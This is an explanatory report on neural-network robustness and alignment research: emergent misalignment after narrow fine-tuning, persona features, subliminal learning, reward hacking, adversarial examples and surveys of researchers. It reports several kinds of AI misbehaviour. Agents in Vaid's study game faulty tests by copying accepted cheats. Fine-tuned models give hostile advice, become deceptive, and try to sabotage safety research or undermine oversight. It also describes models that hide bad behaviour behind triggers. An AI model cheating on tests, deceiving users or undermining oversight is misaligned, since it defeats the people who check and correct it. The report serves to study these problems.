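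Scores also depend on how a test is run. OpenAI reports that changing two settings, one of which makes the model retain its reasoning, raised GPT-5.6's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Testing for brittleness is even harder with open problems than with a question about kiwis, because it is less clear which changes should leave the difficulty the same.

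## Small amounts of training that change behaviour broadly

After training a language model on an enormous amount of text, developers can continue training it on a much smaller set of examples to prepare it for a particular job, such as finding signs of disease in radiology scans. This second stage, called fine-tuning, uses the same gradient descent as the first and, unlike rewording a question, changes the model itself. Training on a narrow task can have broad effects. One early network lost everything else it had learned, and some recent language models kept what they had learned but gave hostile answers on subjects that were not in the examples.

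### New sums that erased old ones

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involve adding 1, such as 4 + 1. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it on 17 sums that involve adding 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were down to 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right.

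A network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss on the new sums, and nothing keeps them at values that give the right answers to the old ones. Researchers had always known that new learning would do some damage, but French writes that "no one realized just how bad it would be". By contrast, people who learn new word pairs forget the old ones gradually.

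Networks that seemed to have forgotten old material had not always lost it completely, since some could relearn it very quickly. Other researchers found that the forgetting disappeared in highly regular subjects if the network first trained on random samples of the whole subject. The long general training of today's language models may protect them in a similar way.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

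Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, discovered the opposite problem by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100.

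Betley then asked it questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills, and it sometimes named leading Nazis as its ideal dinner guests. The team called the effect emergent misalignment and reported it in February 2025. A version of the paper appeared in Nature in January 2026. Nature Asia's press notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The set had eight questions, selected to bring out the behaviour. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%.

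The team fine-tuned other copies of GPT-4o on different data to find out which part of the training mattered. Owain Evans, who leads the group's research, described the results in two podcast interviews, AXRP's *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* (2025) and, later, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to open questions |
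|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | About 20% on the selected questions |
| Nearly the same requests, answered with secure code | 1–2% at most |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, for example for a security class | Mostly absent |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Very rare |

The third row shows that the effect depended on the assistant seeming to deceive its user, since insecure code alone did not produce it. The last row shows that the effect differs from a jailbreak, which removes a model's refusals. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly.

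The effect also varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them more often than GPT-4o; Evans recalled a rate of perhaps 60%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) names the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as one of the two most affected in the original study.

Evans suggests that weaker models may not recognise why hiding a flaw from a novice is harmful. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, on artificial tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks that the original model had learned well, which fits this idea. But researchers at Imperial College London got misaligned answers 40% of the time from much smaller models by training them on bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code.

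These percentages are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Two models with similar rates can also behave badly in different ways.

### What researchers had expected

Before releasing the result, Betley and colleagues asked AI researchers, including safety researchers, to predict it, without revealing that they had already found something surprising. Evans says people did not expect the result, and he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted it.

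The survey is useful because it was done before anyone could claim to have known the result all along, but the evidence is limited. Evans calls it "a little survey" and does not say in either interview how many people took part or how their answers were split. It concerned a single experiment, so it is weak evidence of what the respondents thought of deep learning as a whole. Evans was sceptical at first too, and suspected that fine-tuning had broken the model and made its answers random.

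Researchers disagreed about whether the result was bad news. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that it was "clear evidence of a huge problem" and that current alignment methods look superficial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for pessimism about AI, took it as good news, according to AXRP's interviewer. A little good training might improve a model's behaviour as broadly as a little bad training worsens it. Evans is wary of relying on this, because models often generalise in ways nobody expected.

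### A character inside the model

Evans's explanation starts from the fact that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. The helpful assistant is one character among them. As a simplification, suppose that there are only two:

P(insecure code) = P(helpful) × P(insecure code | helpful) + P(malicious) × P(insecure code | malicious)

Suppose a model gives 999 of every 1,000 answers as a helpful character and one as a malicious character. The helpful character writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time, so the model writes it about 1.1% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the malicious character's share of answers to half, the model writes insecure code 45.5% of the time, but the malicious character also answers half of the questions about dinner guests.

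The model could instead learn to sabotage code and stay helpful about everything else. Evans thinks this is less likely because such an odd character hardly ever appears in the original training text. The same account may also explain why most answers stay normal, since once nearly all the code the model writes is insecure, further training should change it little. In one experiment, repeating the same examples several times hardly raised the misalignment rate.

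Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton and Lewis had applied to image classifiers, to describe the outputs of a middle layer in terms of 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and chose 1,000 features that had become more active. They then tested each one by adding it to the layer's outputs:

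new output = old output + strength × feature's direction

Some features made GPT-4o give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning when applied with a positive strength, and made the fine-tuned models give fewer such answers when the strength was negative. The feature with the strongest effect responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, which was too few to produce any misaligned answers in the tests.

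This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the behaviour. But the team chose the features because they had this effect, and already knew which behaviour to look for. Evans also warns that adjusting a model's internal values can produce gibberish, or behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

Evans and researchers at Anthropic found similar directions by a simpler method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They averaged the model's internal activations over answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtracted the average over answers that don't. The difference is called a "persona vector", and subtracting a multiple of it from the model's internal activations suppresses the trait.

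Even harmless training examples can give a model an unwanted persona. In another experiment, Evans's group trained a model on 90 innocuous facts about a person's tastes and life that together fit only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his politics. After training on about 200 examples of obsolete bird names, some models answered as if it were the 19th century, and one named the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

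### Repairs that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of the insecure code with 35 training steps of four secure code examples each, after which only 0.1% of answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick fixes. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to realign a model almost at once, but largely because of a difference in answer length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly misalign the models. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

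Some repairs leave the bad behaviour in place for certain prompts, so a safety test could easily miss it. Evans's group trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous only when they contained fish or seafood. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Likewise, further training on good examples stopped the insecure-code model from giving bad answers to ordinary questions, but not to prompts that resembled the original coding examples.

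The original experiment was artificial, since no developer deliberately trains a model on hidden security flaws. Anthropic therefore repeated it in conditions close to its normal training, where a model earns rewards for completing coding tasks. Some tasks had loopholes, and as the model learned to cheat on them, it developed unrelated bad behaviour and tried to sabotage safety research. Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

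### Preferences passed on through numbers

Companies often train a cheaper "student" model on the output of a "teacher", a method called distillation. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up traits that the output doesn't seem to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then removed any numbers that might be linked to owls and fine-tuned the student on the rest. The student showed a preference for owls about 60% of the time, according to 80,000 Hours.

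The teacher's preference passed reliably to the student only when both came from the same starting model. Training a Llama model on numbers written by a GPT model did not pass the preference on. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, because the Llama model had learned from much the same text as the GPT model and would probably have picked up such a reference too.

Evans's intuition is that making the teacher prefer owls changes its weights, which slightly alters the numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by changing its own weights in a similar way, which makes it prefer owls too. The team found the same effect in tiny networks that read handwritten digits.

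*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. Researchers have found subliminal learning in several GPT models and in the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but the paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper studies open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The objection probably does not apply to the digit networks, since LoRA is a technique for large models.

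### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Behaviour can also change sharply without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each submission automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

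Vaid then planted cheats in the file, to control exactly what each agent saw.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

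Vaid thinks agents copy the cheat mainly because they take the "accepted" label as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But the file also shows agents a method that works. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

The agents' weights did not change, so unlike emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, this effect came from what the agents had just read. It carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

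The spread of cheating also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents working on one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid did not test whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they ended up in a model's training data.

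## How robustness became a research field, and what its own members say went wrong

Emergent misalignment and cheating by AI agents are recent discoveries, and researchers are still working out how to study them. Research on adversarial examples is more than ten years old, and several leading researchers in the field have publicly judged what it achieved.

In 2014 only a few papers dealt with small changes that fool deep networks. Carlini (2018) wrote a reading guide for newcomers, and by November 2019 it linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. In his 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he put the total at over 9,000 in ten years. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group there continues it with an automatic classifier and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, though the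 change in method means the new count is not strictly comparable. The list covers far more than altered photographs, and many of the latest titles concern language models and robots.

The field also gained workshops and contests. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture was the keynote of a workshop on deep learning security, held alongside a leading computer security conference. In 2021, security specialists from industry ran a contest in which entrants tried to get fake web pages past automatic detectors.

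### DARPA's GARD programme

Public funding followed in February 2019, when DARPA (2019), the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme, or GARD. The announcement gave the altered stop sign as an example of the danger. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the agency wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* page adds two further aims, a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable and tests based on realistic scenarios. The page criticises existing tests for often using "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security".

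Intel and Georgia Tech led one GARD team, in what Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the programme had about 15 partners and that universities did most of the research. DARPA (2021) released its testing tools to the public in December 2021. GARD's products include a platform for testing defences, a toolbox for developers, a set of photographs for studying adversarial patches, and teaching material from Google.

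By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. A senior DARPA official said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences. But the best network on CIFAR-10 that year withstood attack on only about 74% of images, far short of the guarantee in the programme's name. Draper had not expected a perfect defence, but he hoped that sharing the same tools would let developers install each new defence as soon as someone published it.

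### Why small changes became the standard problem

Much of this research used the same game, in which an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and researchers measure robust accuracy. Goodfellow explained in his lecture that researchers wanted to know how a classifier behaves on any input, including images unlike those in the test set. Those images have no labels, and paying people to label every one is slow and expensive. But if a new image is made by changing a labeled one only slightly, it must show the same thing, so the old label still applies and a computer can check the classifier's answer.

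By this reasoning, the limit should allow the largest changes that don't alter what the image shows. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the aim was to keep the changes imperceptible.

The same reasoning guided the choice of how to measure changes. On MNIST, random noise of up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel leaves a handwritten 4 readable. Noise of this kind moved Goodfellow's example by 4.8, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. By that measure, the closest pair of different digits he found, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. (He left out the 1s, because many look like 7s.) A limit loose enough to allow the noise would therefore also let an attacker turn one digit into another. Measured by the largest change in any single pixel, the noise is 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a limit of 0.3 allows the noise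 but is too small to turn one digit into the other.

Goodfellow called the game the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists find convenient to study. The game was clear and easy to score, but extremely hard for defenders to win. He saw it as a tool for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem", and he wanted someone to develop a practical test for more realistic cases.

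He also showed that a defence can do more harm than good when attacks are rare. One defended ImageNet network made fewer errors than an ordinary network under attack, but more on unaltered images. If all errors are equally bad, the defended network is the better choice only when attackers supply at least about 7.1% of the images.

### A game without a real attacker

Goodfellow and four colleagues then made a broader criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). They counted well over fifty recent papers that used the standard game, and objected to those that gave security as the reason. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could see, but found no compelling example.

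Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with obvious changes to the picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing anything about machine learning.

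The game also left out an attacker who changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh such errors, and the paper includes his view separately. He thought the number of possible errors usually mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He also defended research on small changes when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, because that might help security later.

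In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the game as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. But the best defences trained networks directly against the changes the game permitted and gave little protection against others. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed visible changes that left the digits readable, the strongest MNIST defence of the time failed completely. Even within the game, no known method can find the worst possible change quickly in every case, which helps explain why so many defences looked stronger than they were.

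Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a team from universities and companies including Meta, looked for evidence of what attackers do. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites designed to steal passwords and other information. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers reviewed about half of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages seemed to rely on simple visual tricks, some of them decades old, rather than gradients. The team admits that nobody can be sure how a page was made without asking the attacker. The sample also excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, because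 the detector would have marked it as safe. Draper recalled a case from about 2017 in which malware makers worked out how to fool a company's AI detector, but he gave few details.

A deployed system is also harder to study than a single classifier. Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before relying on the content classifiers that researchers usually attack. Spammers typically can't tell which check blocked them.

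The 2021 contest suggested that the number of queries an attacker sends to the target, which researchers often count, is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Four teams got all ten fake pages past all seven detectors. The two winners used only 320 queries but took 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and took 12 days.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images and only 20% included experiments on real systems. They complained that so many researchers had made the same choices that the field had developed blind spots, though they did not call any individual paper wrong.

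### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

AI safety researchers had a reason to study these errors even if criminals never exploited them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, named distribution shift as one of five practical problems. It also warned that adversarial examples could fool a neural network that judges whether another system has met its goal.

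The next year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a conference report by one of its members. Krakovna (2017) thought that attacks were still ahead of defenses but that "the defense side is starting to catch up", partly because there were new ways to detect adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods that year.

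In 2023 members of the team that had beaten KataGo explained why the weakness might undermine alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many alignment proposals rely on helper models. For example, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main system to score highly on it. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training pushes the main system towards them, much as an attacker's search would. Superhuman ability had not made KataGo robust, so the team did not expect helpers to become robust just by becoming more capable. They considered the risk high when a helper provides the training signal, and lower when the main system only imitates human examples.

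One critic replied that people keep checking the main system's answers during training. When it exploits the reward model, they can correct the reward model and continue training. Poor robustness would then increase the human feedback developers need without making the method fail. The KataGo researchers partly agreed, but warned that the method could require an impractical amount of feedback if people had to correct most weaknesses one by one. Because years of research had improved robustness only modestly, they were more hopeful about alignment methods that would work even if the main system fooled a helper.

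### Carlini's warning

Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compared the field with image generation and cryptography. Image generators had improved enormously since 2014, while image classifiers still had the flaw that researchers reported in 2013. Cryptographers had needed less than six years to develop a cipher he called "basically perfect", but undergraduates were still breaking newly published defences against adversarial examples. He credited the field with learning how to test defences properly, and certified robustness on ImageNet had surprised him. He wanted more work on practical systems.

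In 2024 he warned alignment researchers that they could spend ten years the same way and have "nothing to show for it". They had a harder problem and perhaps less time. The goal of an image classifier is easy to state, but nobody knows how to write a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He advised them to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. He also said that attackers matter even to people who mainly fear accidents, because if someone trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, it won't happen by chance either.

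Adam Gleave, one of the KataGo researchers, asked Carlini about the view that text would be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might be, because an image classifier's input has about a million values that can vary continuously, while a text might have a thousand words, each one of about 100,000 tokens. But he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. He could test one for an image classifier in two days, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

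### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Carlini and three colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich have since expanded this warning. In *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, they argue that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with images.

Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. An image attack must limit how much the image changes, because the right answer depends on the image. If the attacker replaces a photo of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. But a language model should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. People also disagree about which answers are harmful. If a model's parameters are public, the attacker can retrain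 the model as well.

The problems are harder to solve partly because text consists of separate tokens, so an attack can't change it gradually as it can change pixels. People have been better than programs at finding inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, although the study that Rando and colleagues cite for this dates from 2024, and more capable models may have changed this. Weak automatic attacks also make it hard to know whether a defence works.

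One of the usual checks for gradient masking is that an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. This check is unreliable for language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automatic attacks on these models often fail even without a limit, so a failed attack no longer shows that the test is faulty.

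Evaluation is harder because researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and a defence that filters answers in a similar way can score almost perfectly while missing the harmful answers that the judge also misses. A model can also look safe by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Companies often change their commercial models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

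Rando and colleagues consider four objections:

- The field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier.
- Preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to withhold certain information in every context. They reply that the same information can be expressed in many ways.
- Developers can surround a model with filters and other safeguards. They agree that this protects users, but say it also makes the system harder for outsiders to test.
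- Newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say the worst case has barely improved.

The fourth objection is stronger than they allow. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the purpose of security as making attacks require more resources, and a model that only a few skilled people can defeat does that. Worst-case robustness matters most where a single successful attack could do great harm. According to the paper's full title, the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", but its argument supports only the narrower claim that nobody can measure robustness reliably enough to tell whether there has been progress.

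### Simpler tests

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state whether a paper is about a real vulnerability or a scientific question. For scientific questions, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions. Schwinn and colleagues, who had reached similar conclusions independently, suggest some examples. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. They could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one hidden input. Because they would know that a successful input exists, they could measure how close each attack method comes to finding it.

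Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work mainly on open models, compare results on shared leaderboards and stop competing to break the newest commercial system. Companies could help by keeping fixed versions of their models available for research. Outside checks of defences matter because adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 published defences against earlier kinds of adversarial example. The team expects fewer such checks for language models, which cost much more to test.

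These tests would be easy to run and score, like the small-change game, but they could repeat its main failure. A defence might learn only to protect one key or block one list of words. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and note that people found some serious weaknesses in language models by hand after automatic attacks had missed them. They also acknowledge that text gives defenders an advantage they did not have with images. A separate model can block a request or an answer based on its meaning, and such filters have performed well in tests.

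## Who changed their minds: interviews, surveys and predictions checked

Carlini, Goodfellow and others have publicly revised their views of robustness research. It is harder to tell whether researchers changed their minds about neural networks themselves. The best evidence would come from people who answered the same question before and after a surprising result, but surveys have rarely covered the same people twice. The two clearest examples were about when machines would outdo human workers and how much AI would affect society. Respondents were not asked whether networks learn the concepts a task requires, so someone could predict an earlier date for machines outdoing workers and still think networks are brittle.

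Surveys that question a new group each time are weaker evidence, because the average answer can shift even if nobody changes their mind. Public statements can be traced to a person, but they come from the few people who choose to make them.

### The same people, asked twice

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents again in 2019 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. The change is not statistically significant in so small a group, but it gives no sign that they had become more optimistic. A new sample in 2019 gave 2060 for a slightly different definition, and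 the full 2016 group had given 2058.

The way a survey frames a question can affect answers more than three years of news. The new survey asked some people to name a year for a given probability, and others to give a probability for a given number of years. Those who named a year gave timelines 57% shorter.

A much larger shift appeared later, between surveys of different groups. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the forecast year for a 50% chance of human-level machines moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, but part of the shift may reflect who answered, because the later survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and had almost four times as many respondents.

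The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) gave in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of people raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

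The remaining 74% could have moved as far as from credit cards to electricity, so that result may be less stable than it looks. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The second round also ended months before AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Twenty-five interviews before GPT-3

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about what might stop deep learning from matching average adults on the thinking that economically useful work requires. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists, neuroscientists and an engineer. The results, published in 2021, list 40 limitations, from adversarial attacks to a lack of conscious perception, though all 25 experts considered deep learning useful.

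Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support their case, and found five:

- whether networks form abstract concepts
- whether their ability to generalise is a reason for optimism
- whether they can learn compact models of cause and effect
- whether long-term planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
- whether they need to learn by acting in the real world

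Optimists and pessimists about generalisation agreed that trained networks do well on test data. Optimists were impressed that networks find useful ways to represent the world without knowledge built in by people, and they expected more data and computing power to extend this. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute". Pessimists thought past success was a weak guide to future progress, because a network needs a disproportionate amount of extra data for each new feature it has to handle. One called the expectation of continued progress a "form of religion".

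An i.i.d. test can't settle this argument, because both sides would expect a high score. They disagree about data from a different distribution than the training data. Cremer chose people for the variety of their views, so the interviews don't show how common each view was. The interviews were also anonymous and took place only once, so nobody outside the project can check whether the pessimists of 2019 are still pessimists.

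### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced large language models. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of all who qualified.

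| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important language problem in practice | 17% |
| Solving some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% |
| Solving some important problems will require strong assumptions designed by experts | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
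| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% |

Respondents had predicted that 47% would agree with the first statement, 30 points more than the actual 17% and the largest gap in the survey. They chose their predictions from five ranges, such as 0–20%, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. Even a perfectly informed group would therefore have been recorded as predicting 10% instead of 17%, but that difference is too small to explain the error. Respondents underestimated support for linguistic structure and expert design.

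Faith in scale looked much more common than it was, perhaps because its supporters were more visible. More than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter, which may have shaped their impression of the field. The 83% who rejected the first statement were not all sceptics in this report's sense. The statement covered "any" important problem and allowed no new techniques, so someone who expected neural networks to succeed after modest improvements would also have disagreed.

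### Surveys since ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared, most researchers still doubted that scale would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at every kind of task. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. TechSpot reports that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. About 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to a forum post, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. AI safety researchers were much more inclined to agree, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with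 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for engineers.

The three surveys suggest that people who expected existing methods to be enough were a minority both before and after ChatGPT. The small differences between 17%, 24% and 27% don't show a trend, because the surveys' questions were about different goals. All three predate the results of 2026.

Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues gathered longer statements from a handful of researchers for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) and planned to repeat the exercise to see how opinions change. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, named adversarial attacks among the remaining problems and wrote that "no AI system today comes close" to people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require finding a rule from a few examples. A year later, OpenAI's o3 model scored above 75% on those puzzles.

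Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher, called the usual way of comparing methods "completely broken for studying distribution shifts", because researchers can design an algorithm using what they know about the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the same problem when they tested invariant risk minimisation. Lipton, who in 2015 thought the concern over "deep flaws" was overdone, later wrote that theory still "hasn't caught up to the state of deep learning in 2014".

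### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus is the best-known sceptic of the period, and his predictions are the easiest to check because he wrote them down. His *Deep Learning* (2018) lists ten concerns. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the networks of 2018 and set no deadline. His forecast is that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares his list to a survey by Hubert Dreyfus during an earlier wave of enthusiasm for AI.

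The list grew out of a 1997 experiment in which Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones. They copied some new even numbers correctly, but turned 15 into 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks never had to output anything else for that digit. The weights leading from the last input digit did not change during training, because gradient descent changes such a weight in proportion to its input, and that input was always 0. Marcus concluded that networks can fill gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them. He saw many of deep learning's later problems, including how much data it needs and how easily it is fooled, as extensions of this one.

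The claims about language and common sense have fared worst. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition. His example was "schmister", defined as a sister aged between 10 and 21, which a person can use correctly straight away. A chatbot can now do the same if the definition is in the prompt. He also wrote that deep learning had "little to offer" on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and that no training set would provide a way to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes. Chatbots trained on web text answer such questions routinely.

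His first concern, that deep learning needs too much data, is still partly right. Language models learn from far more text than a person could read, and the reversal curse showed that they can fail to draw an inference from a fact they learned in training, even when they can easily draw it with the same fact in the prompt.

Marcus's concern about adversarial examples has held up best. In 2018 he wrote that "no robust solution has been found" after four years of research, and that is still true in 2026. His concern about irrelevant sentences, for which he cited Jia and Liang, has held up only partly. Useless details still misled leading models in 2024, but in the 2026 retest, strong models ignored clearly irrelevant ones. Marcus seems to have been too optimistic about deep learning in stable worlds such as Go, where he expected it to work best. Amateurs later learned to beat superhuman Go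 programs with a simple trick.

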